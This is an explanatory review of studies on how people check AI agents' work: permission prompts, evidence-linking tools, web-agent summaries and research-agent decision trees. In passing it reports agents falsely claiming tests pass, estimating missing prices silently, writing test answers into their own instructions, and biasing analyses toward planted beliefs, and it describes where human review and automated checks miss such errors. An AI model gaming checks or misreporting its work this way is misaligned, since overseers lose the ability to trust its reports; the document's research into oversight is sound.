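Some developers treated the plan as a description of the work. One said, "I just look at the plan," and didn't care what the agent did in between. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. Usually that did no harm, but a developer who reads only the plan won't know which steps the agent abandoned.

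Many developers took passing tests as proof that the code was right. This is reasonable if the tests are good and the developer sees the actual test output, so one developer told the agent to run the tests and show the results. Another thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Neither approach works if the developer relies on the agent's statement about the tests instead of the output.

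Developers also skimmed. One developer compared the agent's closing summary with the reasons it had given along the way, and was satisfied when they matched. But the agent wrote both, so both can be wrong even when they match.

When working on something unfamiliar, people tended to trust the agent because they knew too little to check its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but that didn't mean they could have found an error in it.

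How closely developers reviewed code also depended on what was at stake. Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Several split the work into small pieces to make each easier to review, but asking for a correction could mean reviewing everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

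Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, given how much code the agents produced. When the interviews took place, in July and August 2025, the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which leaves developers far more to review.

### Approving actions one at a time

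A developer can approve each action before the agent takes it, instead of reading everything afterwards. A permission prompt is much like one log line shown in advance. The developer sees a command and has to work out what it might damage.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

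Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same people as they tired. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Even so, developers could do several times better than 5% and still miss most dangerous commands.

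Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. A plan comes at a natural pause and sets out choices that a developer may have opinions about, while a prompt interrupts other work for approval of a single command. Users may reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans.

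Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which became the default on several of its plans in August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved and let through six that they refused. Both the check and the testers let through another 110. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but the gap between the check and the testers is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

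The automated check therefore looks like a clear improvement for stopping dangerous commands, but it doesn't help a developer understand the work. A false report that "All tests pass" isn't a dangerous command, so the check isn't meant to block it.

Experienced users had already been moving away from approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

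Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. It also gives a simpler explanation, that people who approve every action rarely need to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run can correct it only by stopping it, so interruptions could rise even if people read less.

In about a third of interruptions, people were giving Claude missing technical information or a correction, which suggests that they had been following the work. In 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also noticed trouble when a run was unusually long, which they could do without reading anything.

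The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a developer could reasonably watch all of it. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. For turns this long, people depend on whatever the agent gives them at the end.

### Linking each claim to the log

If a developer is going to read four claims and not 59 actions, each claim could at least lead to its evidence. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a system that does this in four steps:

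1. Software records the agent's messages, actions and results while it works, and keeps the original transcript.
2. A language model groups the records into small units, such as a command with its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting, editing or checking.
3. The model draws labelled links between them. A command *produces* a file, a test *checks* a change, and a result *supports* a claim.
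4. The reviewer selects a claim and follows the links back to the files, outputs and original records.

In one of their two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with networks, to find the shortest path through a series of points in a given order. The agent checked how the library's other functions handle missing points only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and another test. Its final message mentioned one passing test run. The links show that the first run covered the order of the points and a later one covered missing points, so a reviewer can see what the claim of success applies to.

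Vineis and colleagues' system for turning traces into narratives also attaches a pointer to each piece of evidence. Ordinary code, not a language model, rejects pointers that lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. The system also distinguishes between evidence from the agent's own statements and evidence returned by its tools. An agent's remark that the tests passed would belong in the first category, and the output of a test run in the second.

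How well this works depends on what the trace contains. Agreement between the structured summaries and a person's reading stayed fairly high, averaging 84%, for a second kind of agent whose traces recorded its tool use. It fell to an average of 64% for a third kind, whose traces held mostly the agent's own reasoning. These averages come from only 12 and 8 runs, respectively.

The claim "I edited the payment file" can link to the edit itself, but "All tests pass" describes an outcome, so it has to link to the action that verified it, such as a test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking outcome claims when the log contains no such action. A note reading "no test run found" takes a second or two to read, and it would have shown that the first claim in the table was unsupported.

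A link to a real test run can still mislead. Take this invented log, after which the agent reports that it has fixed a rounding error and that all tests pass:

```
14:02:10  run_tests   result="48 passed"
14:05:41  edit_file   payments.py
```

The claim refers to a real test run that passed, but the agent changed the code three minutes later. Software could catch this by checking that a test run succeeded and that no edit followed it. It takes a person or another model that understands the code to tell whether any of the 48 tests concerns rounding.

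Missing evidence is harder to interpret, because the record may have gaps. Kim and colleagues note that their live recording may not catch every kind of action, so they also keep the full transcript. About 5% of the claims in the SWE-chat reports were that the agent had not done something, and these can be verified only if the record is complete. The matching rules accept "I did not modify the config" if no log entry mentions that file. But the agent could have run a script that changed the file without the file's name appearing in the log.

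Kim and colleagues warn that the links in LEDGER can also be incomplete, unstable or mistaken, since a language model decides what supports what. They keep the original records visible so that reviewers can check the links, but they haven't tested whether reviewers do so or find more errors. The SWE-chat study gives reason for caution because its model also had to decide whether a log supported a claim, and it failed validation by accepting far too many claims as supported. A wrong link may be worse than none if reviewers trust it as readily as the physicians in the dermatology study trusted citations.

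Even a perfect link doesn't establish that the work is good, and Vineis and colleagues state that their method doesn't judge whether the agent's final answer is correct. A link doesn't establish the agent's reasons either, just as the bracket log couldn't show whether delivery dates had determined the order. If an agent briefly considered another option without trying or mentioning it, there is no entry to link to.

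## Checking a web agent's finished task in five minutes

A web agent usually returns only an answer, such as a price or a list of names. To check it, a person has to go back over the pages the agent visited or do the task again, whereas a developer who doubts a coding agent's report can run the program. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check web agents' answers, with 12 participants in each.

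The agent was Magentic-UI, an open-source system for developing and studying agents that people supervise (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). It can browse the web, run code and work with files. Its trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots. The participants all worked for a large technology company and already knew something about agents, so they were probably better prepared than most people who will use one.

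### How an unnoticed assumption decides the answer

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer.

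The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed that, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching. Prices also varied by day, and three people wanted to allow for this in different ways, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices.

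Each of these is an assumption, meaning a choice the agent made where the request gave no instruction and which affects the result. If the two-year-old gets in free, the sum is

saving = 4 × (2*a* + *c*) − *m*

where *a* is the price of an adult ticket, *c* the price for the five-year-old and *m* the cost of the passes. An error of $1 in the adult price therefore changes the answer by $8, and an error of $1 in the child's price changes it by $4. The table uses invented prices and assumes that the passes cost $250.

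| What the agent assumes | Adult | Child | Four visits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not residents, child's price estimated | $40 | $30 | $440 | $190 |
| Not residents, child's actual price | $40 | $26 | $424 | $174 |
| Residents | $32 | $22 | $344 | $94 |
| Not residents, weekends only | $46 | $32 | $496 | $246 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, so a reviewer who recalculates the sum will confirm whichever answer the agent gives. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked calculations or other parts that were easy to verify, and often missed an error elsewhere.

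The agent may have treated the family as residents or non-residents because of how each website was laid out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. For the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that they didn't. Neither request specified where the family lived.

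The other tasks went better, but still had errors. Eight of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart succeeded. In the ninth, the participant believed the trace, which said the agent had added three items, but the cart contained two. Five of ten attempts to collect all of a website's tuna appetizers were wrong, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible.

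Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, and several checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely, which a saving of $190 doesn't. One person noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this somewhat defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. Participants also found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to, which is a problem because eight of them wanted to do something else while the agent ran.

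If the agent asked about every such choice before it started, the person would have to answer a long list of questions, most of which make no difference. Some questions also come up only when the agent reaches a particular page, so it couldn't ask them in advance. The researchers therefore looked for a way to show people the important choices afterwards.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, they designed three summaries:

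- **A flowchart.** Each box is an important action, and arrows show the order. A frame around several boxes marks a repeated job, such as looking up reviews for six different hikes.
- **A text with citations.** A short paragraph justifies the answer and outlines how the agent reached it. Clicking on an underlined name or action brings up the screenshot behind it.
- **A list of requirements and assumptions.** The requirements are what must be true for the answer to be right, each ticked if the agent met it. The assumptions are choices that affected the answer but were hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

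All three came with highlighted screenshots, and the full trace stayed available. Participants were asked to imagine returning to a finished task and to say whether the output was correct. They saw three outputs with each kind of summary, two wrong and one right. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Time on wrong outputs | Accuracy on correct outputs | Time on correct outputs |
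|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7 min 7 s | 92% | 5 min 20 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 4 min 54 s | 83% | 9 min 34 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9 min 2 s | 100% | 8 min 12 s |

The times include thinking aloud and typing a reason. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

The list's large apparent advantage over the flowchart at exposing errors comes from a small sample, with 15 correct judgements out of 23 for the list and 9 out of 23 for the flowchart. The researchers also used a different set of three tasks for each type of summary, so the study can't separate the effect of the summary from how easy the tasks were to check. For example, one wrong output shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, while one shown with the list was a set of five gyms near a museum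 in West Virginia, only two of which qualified. Most people would find the gyms easier to check.

The list also took longest overall, and people using it opened the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of the list's advantage may come from this extra reading, which someone with only five minutes wouldn't have had time to do.

### Why a reasonable process led people to accept wrong answers

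Participants who accepted a wrong output often said they did so because the agent had approached the task sensibly. One believed the answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

A summary of the process mostly describes which steps the agent took, not how well it did them. In the aquarium task, a box labelled "find ticket prices" would look the same whether the agent had found the child's price or made one up. Readers can catch a missing step by comparing the boxes with what they would have done themselves. When one task asked for hikes in Yellowstone recommended by at least three people with kids, a participant correctly objected that the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. But this comparison doesn't reveal a mistake in a step that the agent included and did badly.

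Evidence could reassure people in the same way. Some accepted wrong answers because they could see a source for every point they thought of, and several hadn't looked at all the screenshots. A screenshot of the ticket page proves that the agent opened it, but it takes more work to notice that the price in the answer isn't there.

Hiding the process also caused problems for some participants. One said the list left the context "very torn apart", and another couldn't combine its separate points into a decision. On average, participants liked the list best and the original trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would help most with checking, the original trace came first, narrowly ahead of the list. They may have valued the trace because it included everything, even though people had missed so much when using it in the first study.

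### The controlled comparison

The third study compared one new display with the ordinary trace. The display kept the trace and added the list of requirements and assumptions, each with a short explanation. A requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant lines of the trace and part of a screenshot, and another link opened the website.

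Twelve new participants each checked eight finished tasks, four with each display. Half of the outputs were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks between the displays so differences in difficulty would cancel out. After a soft limit of five minutes, a timer turned red, and the researcher gently reminded anyone who hadn't noticed.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
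|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught a wrong output | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

For the last row, the difference in standard deviations, corrected for the small sample, is

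*g* = (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 × 0.96 ≈ 0.85

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 out of 48 with the new display. The difference comes from two correct outputs that people rejected with the ordinary trace. Nobody rejected a correct output with the new display. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display.

With the new display, people were about as confident in the wrong outputs they accepted as in the right ones, which is more worrying than the overall increase in confidence. Their average ratings were 4.71 for right outputs and 4.82 for wrong ones, compared with 5.05 and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. People using the ordinary trace missed errors, but they had some sense of when they might be missing one. Double-checking only the answers they felt unsure about would therefore have been a useful strategy with the ordinary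 trace, but not with the new display.

### What 12 people can show

The study had too few participants to establish whether the new display makes people more accurate. The interval for the change in accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, an experiment would need roughly 1,700 judgements with each display, rather than the 48 in this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 73% to 77%. The researchers' finding of "no meaningful effect" therefore isn't proof that the display has no effect.

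In the table, only the result about false confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. The result rests on 11 judgements with each display, and the calculation treats these as independent even though the same person could contribute more than one. It is also one of several comparisons that the researchers made on parts of the data. It would be unwise to rely on the size of the effect, but the danger is plausible and later studies could easily check for it.

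The study's setup could also have hidden a benefit. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which works equally well with either display. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. People who only glance at the result might gain more from a list of assumptions, or be more easily reassured by it.

The researchers prepared the highlights, requirements and assumptions by hand. A working product would need software for this, which would sometimes highlight the wrong passage or miss an assumption. Participants with the new display still accepted 11 of 24 wrong outputs, even though it was tidier and more carefully prepared than what they would get in practice.

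### What a green check mark stands for

The display showed a green check mark for each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. A reader could easily take the mark to mean that the work was correct. One participant complained that the mark made the agent seem "100% confident". Another reviewed the plan, requirements and assumptions, found that they all made sense, and concluded that the results were correct.

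Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the marks contributed to the false confidence, but they didn't test a version without the marks. Newer agents still have the problem, at least in programming. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) warns users to expect a coding agent to report faulty work as complete and then build on it. It advises trying out each piece before asking for the next.

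A mark is more useful if it records a check that software ran. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software-engineering students made 1,080 judgements about whether an update had preserved particular behaviours of an AI agent. They took a median of 95 seconds when they saw only the changes, 83 seconds when they also had three raw traces, and 61 seconds when they had a list of checks and results instead of the traces. Compared with seeing only the changes, the list helped them by 1.68 standard deviations and the traces by 0.92. But software can test whether a behaviour has survived an update, while no test can find out where the family going to the aquarium lives.

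Even passing marks from real tests can mislead people about what the tests cover. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the supplied checks. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

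In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than accept the passing checks, but what they did often couldn't have exposed the mistake. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. After people saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, and the improvement seems to have come from choosing better checks and reading the results correctly, though practice may have helped too.

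### Designing a summary around what could be wrong

The three Magentic-UI studies suggest several changes that don't depend on the uncertain percentages. Participants wanted an overview that led to the details, since nobody could take in all the details and the overview alone could hide a bad step. They also wanted the display to separate information the agent hadn't found from information that contradicted the answer. In one task, the agent had to find the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours long and available on a particular streaming service, and it wrongly answered that no film qualified. A page showing that the service doesn't carry a film would support that answer. Failing to find the film on the service is much weaker evidence, and the display should show which of the two the agent had.

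Six participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Some people in the third study wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work. Others became suspicious when a task came with few assumptions or none. Their suspicion was reasonable, because an assumption is listed only if whoever prepares the list notices that the agent had a choice.

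For the aquarium task, with the invented prices from earlier, a summary along these lines might read:

> The family would save $190. An adult ticket is $40, according to the aquarium's ticket page. The agent didn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated $30. The saving assumes the family lives outside Washington State. If it doesn't, the saving is $94.

This version takes about ten seconds to read and has no check marks. It gives the source of each price, so the estimate stands out, and it shows the family that the assumption about residence makes a $96 difference. Nobody has tested it. The studies give some reason to think people would use the last line, but no reason to think it would protect them from a mistake the summary didn't mention.

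Giving the case against an answer may help for a similar reason. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics exam questions that were too hard for most of them to solve. People who saw only arguments for the answer accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Because they were more sceptical of right answers too, their overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 60% compared with 58%. Showing both sides could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

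### A second web agent and a larger group

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It tested a system of the same name with 14 people, who had up to five minutes for each of eight tasks. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than saying whether the agent's answer is right.

HANSEL shortens the trace by selecting the pages that the agent relied on. In 96 runs that the researchers analysed, the agents took an average of 12 steps, but a person needed only about three of them to verify the answer. A language model selects the pages, so nobody has to prepare the evidence by hand. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, and 80% of the pages it picked were relevant. The reader gets each page live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the important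 parts highlighted. If the agent looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the reader can spot the wrong city and correct it on the same page.

The comparison display showed the agent's answer, links to its sources and the step-by-step trace. When people reached the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, but this difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, people corrected it 68% of the time with HANSEL (19 of 28) and 61% without (17 of 28). Average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without.

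People again worked faster and felt more confident, without a clear gain in accuracy. This makes it more likely that clearer displays raise confidence, but the average combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much of the extra confidence was misplaced. Zhang and colleagues did see some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected steps before accepting the answer, much as people had done with the flowcharts.

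How a display presents evidence may not affect people's accuracy much. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged whether AI-generated answers were correct, each using one of three kinds of supporting information. The groups were right 86%, 83% and 81% of the time, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The study didn't involve web agents, but with 54 people in each group, it was more likely than either of the small studies to detect a moderate difference.

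All these displays also start from what the agent found, so they don't show what it missed. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. HANSEL can reveal when an agent consulted no pages, such as when it names a wheelchair-accessible bar from its own knowledge, because there is no evidence to display. But if the agent consults three good pages and misses a fourth with a cheaper apartment, the display looks complete. A tree of the directions the agent considered and dropped would show more of the search, but still not the pages it never considered.

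## Showing which directions a research agent considered and dropped

A research agent searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and runs experiments. It can drop a whole line of inquiry overnight, and the researcher may then spend months building on what is left. The consequences can be greater than when a web agent misses a cheaper apartment and the renter loses some money.

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily, for runs lasting from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what their agents had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an experiment had a built-in limit of 20 samples instead of 2,000, which would widen the margin of error on a percentage from about 2 points to about 22.

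Another researcher noticed that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A third confirmed that the agent had followed its plan, then discovered a mistake in how it carried the plan out.

Other hidden choices were about which direction to take. One agent discarded promising hypotheses without any visible reason. One researcher, who called such choices "forks in the road", had become less willing to give agents long tasks after some bad experiences. Another researcher's agent set out its options with reasons, and the researcher followed its top recommendation about 80% of the time. This suggests that the researcher trusted the agent, but it doesn't show that the recommendations were good.

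Dropped work also affects how much a reader should trust the reported results. If an agent runs 20 experiments and reports only the best one, the evidence looks stronger than it is. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two AI systems that write research papers and found that both favoured experiments with good scores on the test data, which researchers are supposed to save for a final check. They then asked a language model to detect this and three other flaws. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A researcher who returns to a finished overnight run also has the logs but doesn't have time to read them.

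### A tree that starts from the research goal

Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a workspace for reviewing a research agent's run after it has ended. Atlas links the research goal, the agent's decisions and its outputs, which include the papers it found, hypotheses, experiments, findings and longer write-ups.

The goal is at the root of a tree, and each node below it is one turn of the agent's work. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was meant to serve the goal. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it left open for later, and which it ruled out and why.

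Researchers can view the same outputs as a list, a timeline, topic clusters, a table, a plot on two scales such as novelty and feasibility, or a graph of their dependencies. They can trace any output to the turn that produced it, and from there back to the goal.

People recorded rejected options long before AI agents existed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes several formats for this, including issue-based information systems, which list the positions people took on a planning question and the arguments for and against each. Software teams still write architecture decision records, short documents that give a decision, its context and its consequences. Someone has to find time to write these, but an agent can record its options as it works.

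To show how the tree helps, Suh and colleagues invented a researcher called Paul. He studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and uses them to answer a question. He asks the agent when and why the method fails on tasks that require reasoning across long texts. The agent works for an hour and a half and leaves him with 156 outputs, including 120 papers, 14 hypotheses and six experiments.

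The next morning Paul groups the papers by topic and gets three clusters. The cluster on multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from several places, is smaller than the others. It could be small because there's little research on the topic or because the agent didn't look very hard. Paul opens the tree, which in outline looks like this:

```
Goal: when and why does retrieval fail on long-context reasoning?
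 |
 |-- irrelevant material in the results    pursued
 |-- position of the retrieved passages    pursued
 |-- size of the text chunks               pursued
 |-- multi-hop reasoning                   ruled out: question underspecified
 |                                         given the available literature
 |-- two other directions                  ruled out, each with a reason
```

Paul now knows that the agent decided not to pursue multi-hop reasoning further, and he marks the topic as worth revisiting. He can also dispute the agent's reason. The agent judged the available literature from its own search, so if that search was shallow, it could have missed papers that fill the apparent gap.

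Paul then looks at a finding, which the agent rated as highly certain, that the position of a passage hurts performance more than irrelevant material does. He follows the links to the experiment, reads the code and sees that the agent counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly. The effect was smaller in another experiment that measured accuracy differently. The links help Paul find the code, but he needs his own knowledge of the field to see that the measure is too strict.

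### The same rejected directions in an ordinary transcript

For the main study, 14 researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and the agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each question. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace, which had a chat panel with the full transcript and a viewer for the outputs. They could ask the agent questions in both. They had 20 minutes to review each run, and the average run had 170 outputs, which left about seven seconds per output.

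Participants' tasks included tracing where the agent had changed direction, finding a decision they would have made differently, and choosing a next step. Afterwards they rated how well they could tell what the agent had chosen, why, and what it had considered and dropped. The median rating was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. Of the 14 participants, 13 reported a lower workload with Atlas.

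The transcript in the standard workspace contained the same kinds of entries about rejected directions as the tree. An average run had 22 deferred options and six ruled-out ones. People could have found them by scrolling or asking, but they often felt as if the options weren't there. One participant said of the deferred hypotheses in the transcript, "I wasn't able to see that." Atlas mostly changed how the information was arranged, so the study is a fairly direct test of presentation.

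With Atlas, eight participants treated the dropped directions as things they could try. One participant, noticing that the agent had tested only two of its four or five hypotheses, chose the others as follow-up experiments. Knowing which directions failed can also save other people work, so *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes storing them where other agents and researchers can consult them.

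The comparison has some weaknesses. Atlas added six views of the outputs as well as the tree, so the study can't show how much the tree contributed to the lower workload. Each person also reviewed two different runs. The runs reviewed in the standard workspace happened to have more outputs, 190 on average compared with 151 in Atlas, which may have made them harder to review.

The transcript was also better than most because Suh and colleagues had instructed the agent to label deferred and ruled-out options and, at one stage, to explain why its choice beat the runner-up. The second instruction was a request for a contrastive explanation, with the agent's own second choice as the alternative. Without such instructions, an agent may write nothing about the options it drops.

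### Ratings instead of right answers

Suh and colleagues measured what people felt they understood, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people checked the work more accurately. One of the three statements behind the 6.0 score was "I could tell which directions the agent considered but did not pursue." A tree that displays those directions will score well on that statement even if the reader misunderstands why the agent dropped them. Participants also had to explain whether the agent's reasoning for one decision was sound, but the researchers report no scores for their answers.

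The researchers also built the tool they tested, and participants could probably guess which of the two interfaces was new. With Atlas, all 14 felt more confident about their next steps, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display can raise confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

Six participants went on using Atlas for about a week, and one case gives some evidence that it can correct a false belief. The participant had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

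Two participants looked for the reasoning behind the branches and found only the path the agent had taken. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) builds on an older notation for design decisions that records questions, options and the criteria for judging the options. Paul's tree lacks the criteria, so he can't tell from "underspecified" how specific a question had to be, or whether the agent held the three directions it pursued to the same standard. Suh and colleagues plan to add criteria, which would make decisions easier to judge as well as to find.

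The evidence for a similar tool, a graph of a scientific agent's steps, is weaker. In *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), five experts used the graph in seven case studies. It scored an average of 4.29 out of 5 for usability, compared with 2.51 for reading the raw conversations, logs and code. But one of the seven scores for the raw material is 0.8, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. Each of the seven also equals the corresponding graph score multiplied by 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so the experts don't appear to have rated the raw material separately.

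About 96% of the links in these graphs were correct. But after a long run, the software sometimes attached a new branch to the end of the previous one, so an independent idea looked like the next step in an old one. This kind of mistake would matter a lot to someone looking for dropped directions.

### Finding facts about a run

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name for watching and steering agents. The program separates the agent's reasoning from its use of tools, charts how long each part of the work took, and lists the files the agent produced. The researchers tested people with questions that had right answers.

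Eight participants each answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, viewing one in AgentGUI and the other in the standard dashboard for Hermes, the agent that had done the work. In one task the agent trained a model to classify medical images, and in the other it tried to improve the instructions given to a language model for answering medical questions. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information.

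| Measure | Standard dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Both differences were statistically significant, even with only eight people. The test swaps the labels of the two interfaces for some participants and not others, which can be done in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and counts how many produce a difference at least as large as the real one. For time, about six did:

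*p* = 6 / 256 ≈ 0.023

The gain in accuracy is less certain, because one participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. The other seven averaged about 84%, so the typical gain was probably smaller than 13 points.

The questions covered the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, the commands it ran and what went wrong. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about files (74 seconds) and time use (59 seconds), which its file list and chart are well suited to answering. People also knew from the quiz where to look. The study is therefore good evidence that layout affects how fast people can look up facts, but it doesn't show that they could judge the agent's decisions.

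The runs would have allowed a harder test of participants. In one, the agent broke the rules by writing the answers to its practice questions into the instructions it was improving. It scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the test questions. In another run of the same task, the agent noticed it was doing this and rewrote the instructions. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether participants could tell the honest run from the other.

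A test of Atlas could use right answers in the same way. Researchers could follow up the directions an agent dropped, find out which ones would have changed its conclusion, and ask reviewers to pick those out in the tree or the transcript. This would take more work to prepare than a survey, but it would show whether people can use the tree to find a bad decision.

### Whether the recorded reasons decided anything

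The agent itself wrote the reasons in the tree, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. The instructions in the Atlas study are a more specific cause for doubt. They required the agent to produce exactly four hypotheses in each cycle of work and choose two for experiments, so it had to drop two even if all four were excellent. Whatever reason it gave for preferring one hypothesis to another, this limit was part of the true explanation.

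The agent also had to list two or three deferred options at two points in each cycle. An average run had about three cycles, so this instruction alone would produce 12 to 18 of the 22 deferred options. The agent may have come up with some of them to fill the list without seriously considering them.

An experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) shows how a sound reason for a choice can hide what drove it. The researchers gave agents the same data and the same question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent's instructions also included a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs about the answer. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, logged a rationale for each model, and picked one of the 100 to report.

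Agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results after the first round. Their results diverged over the following rounds, and their final selections widened the gap further. On immigration, the gap became 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even in data shuffled to remove any real relationship between immigration and support for welfare.

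The logs of two agents show how this happened. Both ran a simple analysis and found slightly negative effects. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded that immigration consistently reduced support. The other wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that other differences between countries could be distorting the result. It then switched to a different method.

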